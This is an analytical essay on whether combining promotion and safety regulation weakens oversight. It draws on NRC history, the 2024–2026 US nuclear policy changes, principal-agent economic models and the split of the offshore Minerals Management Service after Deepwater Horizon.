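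In 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the fittings on top of the Davis-Besse reactor and prepared to order a shutdown by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the staff let the plant run until February 2002. Workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. No law required the staff to protect the owner's finances, and no reactor program stood to gain. Evidently, a regulator can put an industry's costs ahead of a safety question even without a mandate to promote that industry.

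### The charge of over-caution

Other critics believe the split made the regulator too cautious. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear website, objects that the law lets the NRC consider only the hazards of nuclear energy and radiation, not the danger of too little electricity or the likelihood that a utility without a reactor will keep an old coal plant running. An official who approves a dangerous reactor can expect a public inquiry, but no one investigates the deaths from coal smoke that a rejected reactor would have prevented.

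Those deaths could be numerous. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear plants worldwide prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. The estimate covers only plants that countries built, and we can't infer from it how many more the United States would have built under a different regulator.

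The dispute extends to Three Mile Island. Devanney's *TMI Lessons* criticizes the Rogovin report for treating it as obvious that an accident with no detectable radiation harm to the public was intolerable. On this view, the inquiries asked the NRC to eliminate events that a society choosing between energy sources might reasonably accept. The opposing argument is that half the core had melted for reasons the experts had not foreseen, so nobody could be sure the next accident would be as harmless.

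The critics' best evidence is the industry's record. As of 1986, utilities had not ordered a new plant since 1978. Critics often point out that the first power reactor to go from initial application to commercial service under the NRC was Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in 2023. Getting a new design approved is also expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says its application cost more than $500 million and took two million hours of work to prepare. The NRC accepted the application for review in 2017 and certified the design in 2023.

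The timing does not fit the critics' case very well. Reactor orders dried up before Three Mile Island, so the rules that followed the accident cannot have started the decline. Demand for electricity had been doubling about every ten years, but after the oil shock of 1973 it grew less than half as fast, and utilities cancelled coal plants too. High interest rates especially hurt projects that took a decade to build. Licensing reviews had also been getting longer under the AEC, even though it had strong reasons to speed them up.

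The NRC also did not stop the plants that were already under construction. In the nine years after August 1980, it licensed over 40 more reactors to run at full power. Two of the most bitter disputes, over Seabrook in New Hampshire and Shoreham on Long Island, arose because state governments refused to take part in emergency planning, and the NRC had no power to compel them. It licensed Shoreham to run at low power, but the plant never entered commercial service.

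Research on construction costs gives the critics only partial support. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. It also finds that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation explains only part of the increase. But regulation can also raise soft costs. If a rule changes during construction and a crew has to redo a wall, some of the expense appears as labour and supervision.

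Two recent projects show how hard it is to assign the blame. Vogtle's two new reactors, licensed in 2012, took about seven years longer to finish than planned and cost more than twice as much as expected. A new NRC rule on aircraft impacts had forced changes to the design, but the builders also began with incomplete drawings, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. NuScale's first customers, a group of utilities based in Utah, cancelled their plant in November 2023, after the NRC had approved the design. The expected price of the plant's electricity had risen by about half, and too few towns had signed up to buy it.

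The complaint about the NRC's incentives is reasonable, because a regulator that gets no credit for the electricity a reactor produces will probably undervalue that electricity. The claim that separation caused the collapse of nuclear construction is much weaker. Congress could address the incentive problem without giving the NRC a duty to promote nuclear power. It could tell the agency to count the benefits of nuclear power when writing rules and to reach decisions promptly, without making it responsible for how many reactors are built.

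### New instructions from Congress and the president

The ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2 and President Biden signed in July 2024, came close to that remedy. Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act also reduced the NRC's hourly fees for applicants with advanced designs. In January 2025, the commissioners adopted a new mission of protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology.

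An agency can comply with this Act by dropping useless requirements and responding faster, without taking an interest in whether anyone orders a reactor. But "enabling" deployment is a different job from policing it, and an official who wants to overrule a cautious engineer can now cite the Act's wording. The Act's effect depends largely on who decides which limits are unnecessary.

President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, and told it to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. It also required what the NRC calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*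 describes the order as telling the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear development. That is very nearly a promotional mandate, and the president imposed it without merging any agencies or changing the 1974 Act.

Three weeks later, on 13 June 2025, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Trump had first nominated Hanson in 2020, Biden had made him chairman, and his current term ran until 2029. Hanson said that the president had removed him without cause, contrary to existing law. The White House did not accuse him of neglect or malfeasance, and a spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals. Later that year, the Supreme Court took up the wider question of whether Congress may restrict such dismissals. Whether or not Hanson's dismissal was legal, the remaining commissioners had learned that they could lose their jobs for disagreeing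 with the president's nuclear program.

A February 2025 order also gave the White House a say in the NRC's rules by extending White House review of major regulations to independent agencies. The NRC now addresses that review in its formal notices. The agency survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s, as Wellock and Boyle recount, but the 2025 instructions are already changing its rules.

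The NRC first issued its broadest revisions as proposals. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page package from July that may be the most consequential in a generation. On 11 September, the NRC proposed a further overhaul of licensing and oversight for both existing and new plants. It then finalised some narrower rules in the autumn. On 30 October, it completed new procedures for contested licensing hearings, according to Newsroom America, a site that carries government statements. The new procedures should settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

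The NRC then changed the role of its committee of outside safety advisers, whose doubts about the Lagoona Beach reactor the AEC had tried to keep confidential in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) carries the 12 November announcement that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, so that the NRC can meet the order's deadlines. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change.

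There is a good case for limiting the expert committee's review to what is novel, since reviewing a tenth copy of a familiar reactor is a poor use of its time. The risk is that the NRC must decide beforehand what counts as novel. The part that blocked the coolant at Lagoona Beach was a late addition to the design, and the advisers will now be less likely to see such details in a reactor that the NRC considers routine.

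### Reactors that the Energy Department approves

The government has also created a way for reactors to start operating without first going through the NRC. On the same day as Executive Order 14300, Trump ordered the Energy Department to approve private test reactors under its own authority, with the goal of at least three achieving a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The department selected 11 projects in August 2025. It also gives the nuclear industry research money and loans, so one agency is again both promoting these reactors and judging their safety.

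Congress anticipated something like this in 1974, when it required an NRC licence even for the government's own new demonstration reactors if they were meant to show that a design was suitable for commercial use. The new program depends on treating its reactors as research. That is plausible for a small experiment, but less so when a company hopes to sell the same design a few years later.

The approvals are also harder for outsiders to examine. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its internal safety directives for these reactors and shared them with the companies but not with the public. The NRC must publish a proposed rule and answer comments on it before it can change its own safety rules.

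The two routes meet when a company wants to turn its test reactor into a commercial product. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to review only the risks of the new application, not those that the Energy Department or the Department of War (the Pentagon) has already addressed. Read literally, this would bind the regulator to the promoter's safety judgment.

The rule that the NRC completed on 22 October 2026 is more careful. Applicants may cite an earlier authorisation as evidence that a design works, but they must still show how that evidence satisfies the NRC's own regulations and account for any change in the design, site, hazards or underlying safety assumptions. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency received 136 distinct comments and clarified in response that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. The rule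 was the first major change to reactor regulations the agency had completed under the order.

Using the department's test data is sensible, and the AEC's regulatory staff would have welcomed more of it. The difficulty arises when a reviewer doubts the department's conclusions as well as its measurements. The text of the rule lets that reviewer ask for more evidence, but doing so will take some courage given the 18-month deadline and the order against revisiting old risks.

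### The government's interest in Westinghouse

On 28 October 2025, the Commerce Department announced a partnership with Brookfield and Cameco, the Canadian companies that own Westinghouse, to build at least $80 billion worth of Westinghouse reactors in the United States. According to Cameco's announcement, the government would arrange the financing and help with permits and approvals in return for a share of Westinghouse's future gains.

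The government's interest in Westinghouse takes effect only once the government has made final commitments to build reactors worth at least $80 billion. The government is then entitled to 20 percent of whatever Westinghouse pays out to its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. If Westinghouse goes public, the interest turns into a right to buy shares, and the $17.5 billion threshold applies to the company's value instead. At a value of $40 billion, for example, the interest would be worth 20 percent of $22.5 billion, or $4.5 billion. Each further billion in value would add $200 million. Under certain conditions, the government could require the company to go public.

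By late 2026, the plan had advanced but was far from complete. In June, the Energy Department conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans, which happens to match the threshold in the Westinghouse deal. World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026) explains that the loans will pay for parts that take years to make, for up to ten of Westinghouse's large AP1000 reactors. The department wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Associated Press' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026) links the program to data centres' rising demand for electricity. The loans alone would not meet the $80 billion condition.

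In July, Westinghouse filed to go public. *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO* (Camacho, 2026) describes the partnership as including an equity stake for the government. The share sale had not yet happened on 22 October (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Westinghouse is adding more fuel to a nuclear revival ahead of IPO*, 2026).

The NRC owns no part of this interest, and its staff will not profit from it. The agency approved the AP1000 design years ago, so it does not have to choose now between rejecting the reactor and protecting the government's investment. The conflict would come later, for example if inspectors found defective welds at several sites and wanted to stop work. That would delay reactors the government had financed and reduce the value of its stake, when it had already promised to help the company with approvals. The AEC subsidised the industry, but it had no comparable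 claim on a reactor builder's profits.

### How much separation remains

The protections that leave a public record have lasted best. When the NRC proposed in April 2026 to rely on Energy Department approvals, it had to publish the text, take comments and state what applicants must still prove. Anyone can compare its final rule with the president's order and see where the agency stopped short of it. That comparison would have been much harder at the AEC, where the same commissioners set the development goals and settled safety disputes in private.

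A separate budget has also helped. The AEC moved money from emergency cooling research to breeder reactors, and the Energy Department cannot divert the NRC's money that way. The NRC recovers most of its costs in fees from the companies it regulates. But it can spend only what Congress approves, and the White House reviews its budget request first, so either can restrain the agency without capturing it.

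The 1974 Act could not guarantee that later politicians would want a regulator with a single job. Congress changed the NRC's mission by an ordinary vote. The president gave it a growth target and removed a commissioner with four years left in his term, without changing the agency's formal place in government. The NRC can still order work on a Westinghouse reactor to stop and publish its reasons, but the president who chooses its chairman also leads the government that is lending the money and expects a share of the profits.

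## Why would one job weaken the other?

One job can weaken the other when an agency's superiors can see and reward the results of only one. The agency then shifts effort to that job, even if nobody is corrupt or careless about danger. Economists developed this argument for private firms before applying it to governments. Related theories explain why keeping two jobs together can still be better, and why a regulator whose only job is safety may become too cautious.

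### Effort goes where others can see the results

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from the same worker. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well, but they don't measure curiosity or creative thinking. Since a teacher's time is limited, a bonus for test scores raises effort on basic skills partly by taking effort away from everything else.

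They prove a stronger result about a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how carefully it is done, and the job is worthless without some care. If an hour of work takes the contractor the same effort whether he spends it on punctuality or on care, even the smallest bonus for punctuality will lead him to put all his effort there. The owner does better to pay a flat fee. The contractor will do a moderate amount of work for that fee and doesn't mind how he divides it, so the owner can simply ask for care.

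A reactor opening has a date, an output in megawatts and often a ceremony. An accident that a careful review prevented leaves no trace, and even the reviewer usually can't tell whether the reactor would have run safely without the review.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who cannot reward the hidden task can reduce the reward for the visible one or give the two tasks to different people. In their model, an employer divides many small tasks between two equally able workers, one of whom will work longer than the other. The best division gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other worker the hardest. The employer can then offer strong incentives for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest.

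This is probably the best theoretical argument for structural separation, but it applies only when an employer can assign the tasks to different people. A factory worker paid by the piece can always trade quality for speed. A licensing reviewer can do the same, because the person who decides how thoroughly to check a design also decides how long the check takes. The 18-month limit that President Trump set for the NRC in 2025 therefore means that even an agency that only regulates has one task that is easy to observe, meeting the deadline, and another that is hard to observe, checking the design thoroughly.

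### Careers take the place of bonuses

Civil servants rarely receive large bonuses. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that they instead work mainly for their reputations, which affect their chances of promotion, re-election or a job in industry. What they work on then depends on what others judge them by.

Such habits can sustain themselves. If universities select students on their mathematics grades, students neglect Latin, and Latin grades then show so little about ability that universities are right to ignore them. Tirole describes a defence official in the same position. His superiors judge him by whether his weapons programs start and continue, so he gives little attention to their cost, and his superiors learn nothing about his talent from the cost figures.

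Officials may specialise in this way even when their superiors would notice success in either task. Suppose only able officials can succeed at either one. A single success then proves ability, so an official does best to put all his effort into one task. He will divide his effort between them only if he needs to succeed at both to prove his ability.

*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) concludes that having several missions weakens the incentives of an agency's officials. The effect is stronger when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders cannot tell which one the officials are pursuing. Tirole's explanation is that an official in such an agency gets only part of the credit for a success and part of the blame for a failure. The paper also finds that officials have stronger incentives when they specialise, which again favours separating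 promotion from regulation.

The AEC fits only part of this theory because its mission was clear. People in Washington knew it was supposed to get reactors built. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Tirole quotes, described a problem closer to the AEC's. He wrote that an agency with a strong mission gives other tasks "perfunctory attention, if any at all". His examples include engineers at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, who thought harder about generating electricity efficiently than about protecting the environment. The legal scholar Eric Biber similarly argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that an agency with several goals tends to neglect the secondary ones that are hard to measure and interfere with its main goal.

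Tirole adds that a forceful leader can change which of an agency's missions its officials expect to be judged on. This may be why James Schlesinger could move the AEC some way towards regulation in 1971 without a new statute.

### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented, but they show how a modest bias in credit can produce a large bias in effort. An agency has 10 units of effort. It spends *a* units on promotion and the remaining 10 − *a* on safety, and it chooses *a* to maximise

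√*a* + *w*√(10 − *a*).

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The weight *w* is the credit the agency gets for safety results compared with promotional ones. At the best split, one more unit of effort would earn the same credit in either job, which happens when *a* = 10/(1 + *w*²).

If both jobs earn full credit (*w* = 1), the agency spends 5 units on each. If safety earns half the credit (*w* = 0.5), the agency spends 8 units on promotion and 2 on safety. Halving the credit cuts safety effort by 60 percent, and the safety result falls from √5 (about 2.24) to √2 (about 1.41).

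Now suppose the legislature creates a separate safety agency and gives it 5 units. The agency spends all 5 on safety, because it has nothing else to spend them on, and the safety result returns to 2.24. The promotional agency has 5 units instead of 8, so its result drops from 2.83 to 2.24. The gain in safety depends on how much the legislature gives the new agency. If the legislature cares as little about safety as the old agency's superiors did, it may give only 2 units, and the split will have achieved nothing.

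Combining the two jobs can improve safety if they share knowledge. Suppose working alongside reactor designers multiplies the result of safety effort by *k*. The combined agency, still spending 2 units on safety, achieves *k*√2, which beats the separate agency's √5 once *k* exceeds about 1.58. If the agency gets credit for the improvement, safety work becomes more rewarding and the agency does more of it, so a *k* of about 1.30 is enough.

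Reactor experts were scarce in 1956, so *k* may well have been above either figure then, and it should fall as such a shortage eases. The advantage disappears if the promotional staff don't share their knowledge with the regulatory staff, so putting both groups in one agency is not enough.

### When combining the jobs pays

Before 1982, one agency in the Department of the Interior leased offshore tracts and another supervised the drilling. The two coordinated poorly, and Carrigan describes the results as turf wars, duplicated work and tasks that neither agency did. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) combined the two jobs, so leasing officials and drilling regulators could use the same environmental studies.

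Carrigan uses a formal model to ask when this is worth doing. A politician wants to prevent a large oil spill and collect a target amount of oil revenue, with a fixed budget for both. Outside conditions can make spending on either goal effective or useless. A rise in the oil price, for example, might make revenue easier to collect but spills harder to prevent. A combined agency learns the conditions for both goals before it divides the money. If the politician creates two agencies, she must set their budgets before anyone knows the conditions, and neither agency can later pass money to the other.

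The combined agency is unsure which goal the politician values more, a problem Carrigan calls goal ambiguity. It hedges by dividing the money between the goals more evenly than she would like. An agency with a single goal does not have this problem. Combining the jobs is therefore better when the gains from coordination outweigh the losses from ambiguity.

As an invented example, suppose the politician values preventing the spill alone at 0.25, collecting the revenue alone at 0.75, and achieving both at 3. Conditions favour each goal half the time, independently. By Carrigan's formulas, she would give a separate safety agency a quarter of the budget, and it would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. A combined agency that knew her preferences would give safety 37.5 percent of the budget when conditions favoured both goals, and all of it when they favoured only safety. It would succeed on safety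 about 34 percent of the time, and would also meet the revenue target slightly more often than a separate revenue agency would.

The advantage of combining the two jobs grows as the politician values achieving both goals more, and is greatest when the conditions for the two goals are unrelated. If those conditions always moved together, or always in opposite directions, she could predict them well enough to set sensible budgets in advance. Ambiguity does less harm when the conditions tend to move together, because she would then want a fairly even division anyway.

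These results depend on strong assumptions. Carrigan assumes that the agency wants exactly what the politician wants, which rules out the drift towards visible work that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Carrigan also assumes that bad conditions make safety spending useless, so a sensible agency in the model stops spending on safety. In practice, drilling in deeper water or using an untried reactor design usually calls for more inspection.

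The model also measures success by the politician's preferences, which may differ from the public's interest in safety. In the invented example, she cares more about revenue. If a combined agency were certain of this, it would give safety 37.5 percent of the budget when both goals were achievable. If it were only 60 percent sure, it would give safety 47.5 percent, which would leave the politician worse off even though safety received more money.

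A politician who wants growth can get it under either structure, by underfunding a separate regulator or pressuring a combined one. MMS kept the same basic structure for most of its existence, yet its priorities changed. According to Carrigan, regulation was a primary focus of more than 20 congressional hearings in the agency's first 13 years and an important subject of only one in the next 15. By the mid-1990s, the agency's leasing and environmental program had lost $29 million to regulation, but between 1996 and 2009 it gained almost $5 million more than the regulatory program.

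MMS's structure stayed the same while the change took place, so it cannot by itself explain the change. It may still have made the change easier, because officials can move staff and attention within an agency without asking Congress. The fall in hearings might also partly reflect a belief that drilling had become safer.

### Why a safety-only regulator may be too cautious

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a "reverse problem" that has received less attention in debates about splitting agencies. A worker who owns his equipment keeps its future value, so he may use it too cautiously or spend too long maintaining it. The remedy is to reward him more for what he produces. A safety regulator that gets no credit for the electricity plants produce may be too cautious for a similar reason.

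Suppose, again with invented figures, that delaying a reactor for a year would cost the public $100 million in lost electricity and reduce the expected losses from accidents by $20 million. A regulator judged only by accidents will order the delay because an accident is the one result that can end its staff's careers, even if they are neither timid nor hostile to nuclear power.

This argument and the earlier one, that agencies neglect safety because nobody sees the accidents they prevent, can both be true at different times. If a severe accident happens about once in 30 years and an agency's head serves for five, the chance of facing one in office is roughly one in six. The head gets credit for new reactors while still in office, and so is tempted to neglect safety in quiet years. After an accident, everyone is watching for the next one, and the head is tempted to refuse too much. A promotional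 mandate makes the neglect worse but offers some protection against excessive refusals.

Tirole suggests another approach, which is to make use of one-sided agencies. Officials who argue for a single cause, like opposing lawyers, have a reason to find evidence that the other side would rather ignore. But lawyers don't decide their own cases, and the NRC has the final say on reactor safety.

### How to tell the explanations apart

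A lenient decision may therefore have several possible causes, including ordinary regulatory capture. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) models a regulator that may side with the monopoly whose prices it controls. A trustworthy regulator would do best if it could pay the company as well as set its prices. If the regulator might collude with the company, banning payments can work better, depending on how much there is to gain from collusion and how willing consumers are to investigate. The model concerns prices, but it suggests a reason not to let a safety regulator hand out subsidies, as the AEC did, even if doing so would take no effort away from safety.

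Capture and a promotional mandate should lead to different treatment of newcomers. A captured agency protects the companies that already have influence over it, and may favor keeping their competitors out. An agency that has to make the industry grow has reason to favor more reactors, whoever builds them. When an agency with no promotional job is lenient, as at Davis-Besse in 2001, that also suggests a cause other than the mandate.

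If the multitask argument is right, an agency should most neglect the safety work whose results are hard to see, and this should be visible in its budgets and staff timesheets. The AEC's record fits this quite well. It moved to tighten its limits on radioactive releases, which anyone with instruments could check, but took money from research on emergency cooling, which would matter only in an accident. The comparison is not quite fair, because most plants could easily meet tighter limits.

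Goal ambiguity should weaken both jobs, and asking staff what their agency is for should reveal it. In the federal surveys that Carrigan analysed, fewer employees of multiple-purpose regulators understood how their work related to the agency's goals. Carrigan and Poole warn that such confusion can also reduce motivation and effort. A clear instruction from the top ought to reduce the confusion, but would do little about a bias in what superiors reward.

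Political pressure is easiest to recognise from its timing. If an agency's decisions change soon after an election or the arrival of a new committee chairman, while its structure and staff stay the same, political pressure is the more likely cause. An overcautious regulator should delay decisions even when its own analysts think the risk is small, particularly in the years after an accident. If coordination is lost, the agencies would duplicate studies, or the regulator would wait for data that the promotional agency already has.

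The cleanest test would be to split an agency without changing its staff, total budget or political superiors, and see whether the neglected work recovers. The 1974 reorganisation was not such a test, because the industry was losing orders and support in Congress at about the same time.

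## Do agencies with both jobs perform worse, and does splitting them help?

In the 2000s, American agencies that combined regulation with another major job met fewer of their goals than other agencies did, but this does not show that splitting such agencies helps. The Department of the Interior split its offshore oil agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), into three parts after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Offshore safety practices have improved since then, but the government and the industry changed so much else at the same time that nobody has isolated the effect of the split. In July 2026, the department merged two of the three parts again.

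### A comparison of 144 agencies

From 2002 to 2008, the White House budget office graded about 1,000 federal programs, covering nearly the whole government. Carrigan took the part of each grade that measured, from 0 to 100, how far a program had achieved its goals. Carrigan assigned 1,062 programs to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's scores, giving more weight to programs with more funding. An agency counted as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

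| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The 106 agencies that did not combine the two kinds of work averaged 56.9, 9 points more than the multiple-purpose regulators. If combining them made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time (p = 0.017). The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leanings, and about the same when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department. Better leadership in some departments than in others therefore does not fully explain it.

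At multiple-purpose regulators, the regulatory programs scored about the same as the other programs, averaging 49.0 and 48.2 respectively. This does not support the usual argument for splitting these agencies, which is that regulation suffers because the other job comes first. It fits goal ambiguity better, since that should weaken both jobs. But staff at these agencies were only slightly less clear about how their work related to the agency's goals. In federal surveys, 29 percent strongly agreed that they knew this, compared with 32 percent elsewhere, and accounting for this difference did not remove the gap in performance between the two groups of agencies.

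Carrigan suspects that coordination explains some of the rest. An agency whose tasks depend on each other has a harder job than one with a single task. If Carrigan is right, a split would not remove the difficulty, because the staff would still need each other's work but would no longer share a boss.

The equal averages could still hide neglect, since some agencies may neglect regulation while others neglect their other work. The budget office also scored programs against goals that the agencies had helped set. An agency that cared little about safety could have chosen modest safety goals and met them.

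The comparison is weakest for agencies that only regulate. There were just 11, and their scores varied so much that their average of 63.3 has a standard error of about 6 points. This matters because splitting a multiple-purpose regulator is supposed to create an agency of this kind.

The scores also favoured agencies with conservative leanings, perhaps because George W. Bush's budget office awarded them. The difference in leanings between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior corresponded to about 11 points in score, more than the gap Carrigan was trying to explain. Carrigan adjusted for leanings, but the available measure of them did not distinguish the mine safety regulator from the rest of the Department of Labor.

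A bigger reason for caution, for a legislature considering a split, is that the study compared different agencies over the same years and did not follow any agency through a split. Carrigan calculates that separating the two kinds of work would raise an average multiple-purpose regulator's score by about 20 percent, but this assumes that the combination caused the low score. Congress may instead have given several jobs to agencies whose work was already harder. The comparison could also understate the harm from combining jobs if governments had already broken up the worst combined agencies, because the ones that remained would look better than such agencies generally are.

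The second job also need not be promotion, so the gap does not measure the harm a promotional mandate does. Carrigan made similar comparisons for six other kinds of work, including lending and research. For five of them, agencies that combined the work with something else did not score significantly worse than other agencies. Regulation seems unusually hard to combine with other jobs, but the study cannot show which other jobs cause the trouble.

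### How one offshore agency acquired three jobs

The MMS is now a standard example of an agency whose other jobs weakened its regulation, but the government created it because another agency had neglected one of its own jobs. The US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had been responsible for collecting the government's oil and gas royalties since 1926, and government auditors had complained about its performance since the late 1950s. In 1982, an independent commission found that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies took oil from the field without reporting it. The Survey had left collection to its 11 regional offices, where most staff cared more about science.

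Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS in January 1982 to take over the royalties. Later that year, he gave it offshore leasing and the supervision of offshore drilling, which two other agencies had been sharing badly. The change was popular. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had already recommended that the department consider combining its mineral work. *Time* magazine, though highly critical of Watt, counted the royalty reform among his few sensible policies.

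The department separated its revenue collectors from other staff so that revenue collection would not be neglected again. Accountants and auditors worked mainly in Lakewood, Colorado, while the offshore division's engineers, biologists and inspectors were mostly in Louisiana and elsewhere along the Gulf of Mexico. This was a much firmer internal separation than the AEC had attempted when it moved its regulatory staff to Bethesda.

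The split did not make the revenue division good at its job. By April 1985, the Bureau of Indian Affairs had been waiting 17 months for the division to review 11 accounts on behalf of Native American landowners. The division had finished three and found another $59,000 owed to them. It admitted that its Lakewood office had lost the request for almost a year. Between 1992 and 2000, the division had two major reorganisations and at least three minor ones. Revenue staff no longer had to compete with scientists for attention, but they still needed working computers and reliable information from other agencies.

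### The Deepwater Horizon spill and the split

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster killed 11 people and released about five million barrels of oil, according to *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. The largest previous American offshore accident, near Santa Barbara in 1969, released at most 100,000 barrels.

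About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the MMS because its missions conflicted. The government earns royalties only when companies produce oil, and strict safety rules can slow production. The MMS leased the seabed and collected the royalties, so it had reasons to regulate drilling leniently.

There were signs that the MMS had been lenient with the companies it regulated. Inspectors at its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted lunches, tickets to sporting events, and hunting and fishing trips from offshore companies. Some of the agency's scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled their warnings about environmental risks.

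Local hiring is a more obvious explanation for what happened at Lake Charles than the agency's structure. One employee told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with company staff all their lives. A safety agency with no other job would have had the same problem if it hired from the same towns. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, the worst misconduct that investigators uncovered at the MMS, including sexual relationships with people in the industry, was mainly in the revenue division, which did not inspect rigs.

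The department separated revenue collection first, on 1 October 2010, because it could transfer the division largely intact. Separating leasing from safety took another year because both relied on the same studies and procedures. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which oversees safety, became separate agencies in October 2011.

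### How far the conflict explains the lax oversight

Carrigan argues that collecting revenue had little effect on how the MMS regulated drilling. In 2008, 56 percent of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and less than 1 percent in Louisiana, while 5 percent of its engineers and investigators worked in Colorado and 69 percent in Louisiana. The revenue and offshore divisions' computers were not fully linked. When oil companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the corrections on to the people who checked royalties. They presumably would have done so if they had been sacrificing safety to bring in more revenue.

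One more lease would have made no difference to the MMS's budget, though critics also pointed to the agency's funding as an apparent reward for leasing. In the 1990s, Congress let the MMS charge an extra $2 an acre in rent on new leases and keep some of the proceeds for its offshore division. Congress fixed in advance how much the agency could keep, and the extra rent brought in more than that. The MMS expected to pass $27 million of the extra rent on to the Treasury in 1998. Companies also paid this rent only on leases that were not yet producing oil, so helping a company start production would have ended the rent.

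This evidence is mostly about ordinary staff. Carrigan concedes that the agency's most senior officials, who were responsible for both divisions, might have been willing to weaken regulation. According to a review of Carrigan's later book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress almost abolished the MMS a little over a decade after its creation, and the revenue it brought in then helped secure its future. A director who remembered this had a reason to avoid fights with the industry, no matter how separate the divisions were.

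Leasing is a more likely source of conflict, because the division that leased the seabed also policed the drilling. Carrigan accepts that the two jobs could conflict but argues that politicians decided which took priority. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, President George H. W. Bush banned drilling in many areas, and Congress gave the MMS new duties to prevent spills. By the mid-1990s, Congress wanted more domestic oil, so it cut royalties to encourage drilling in deep water, although the technology to do this safely was not yet available. In 2006, it told the MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year.

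The public also increasingly favoured production. Shortly before the spill, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". The MMS's cooperation with industry, which critics later held against it, also had political support. The agency developed safety standards jointly with oil companies, and the Clinton administration gave it awards for its new approach to regulation.

Congress also favored the revenue division over the offshore division in its funding. After inflation, the offshore division's budget fell by 38 percent in the 15 years to 1997, and its safety program lost 24 percent. The revenue division's budget grew by almost half between 1983 and 2002. In years when the main House oversight committee questioned the MMS about revenue, and in the year after, the revenue division's budget rose by about $9 million a year more than the offshore division's. At other times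 there was no clear difference.

So Congress may have been more prone than the agency's staff to put effort where results are visible. Legislators could see missing royalties in an audit, and paid for more auditors and better computers.

Carrigan also argues that if revenue collection had been crowding out safety at the MMS, Congress's oversight would probably have revealed the problem, yet for years Congress mainly criticised the revenue work. But legislators easily overlook neglected safety work until there is an accident, so their silence is weak evidence that the MMS was doing that work properly.

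The case against the conflict explanation is convincing for revenue but only partly convincing for leasing. A separate safety agency would have faced the same president, Congress and public, and Carrigan suspects that critics would have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted them. But a separate agency would not have had to prepare eight million acres for lease within a year. An agency head with that deadline may well move people from checking drilling plans to preparing the sale. Splitting the agency would have prevented that transfer, though it would not have protected the safety staff from a president who wanted more oil.

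### Offshore safety since the split

The new safety bureau started slowly. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that, more than four years after opening, the bureau still used investigation procedures from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between penalties such as warnings and fines. In 2011, the bureau had made its regional environmental staff report directly to a chief at headquarters, so that their concerns would get enough weight. In February 2015, it reversed this reform and put them back under the regional directors, and GAO could find no clear reason for the change.

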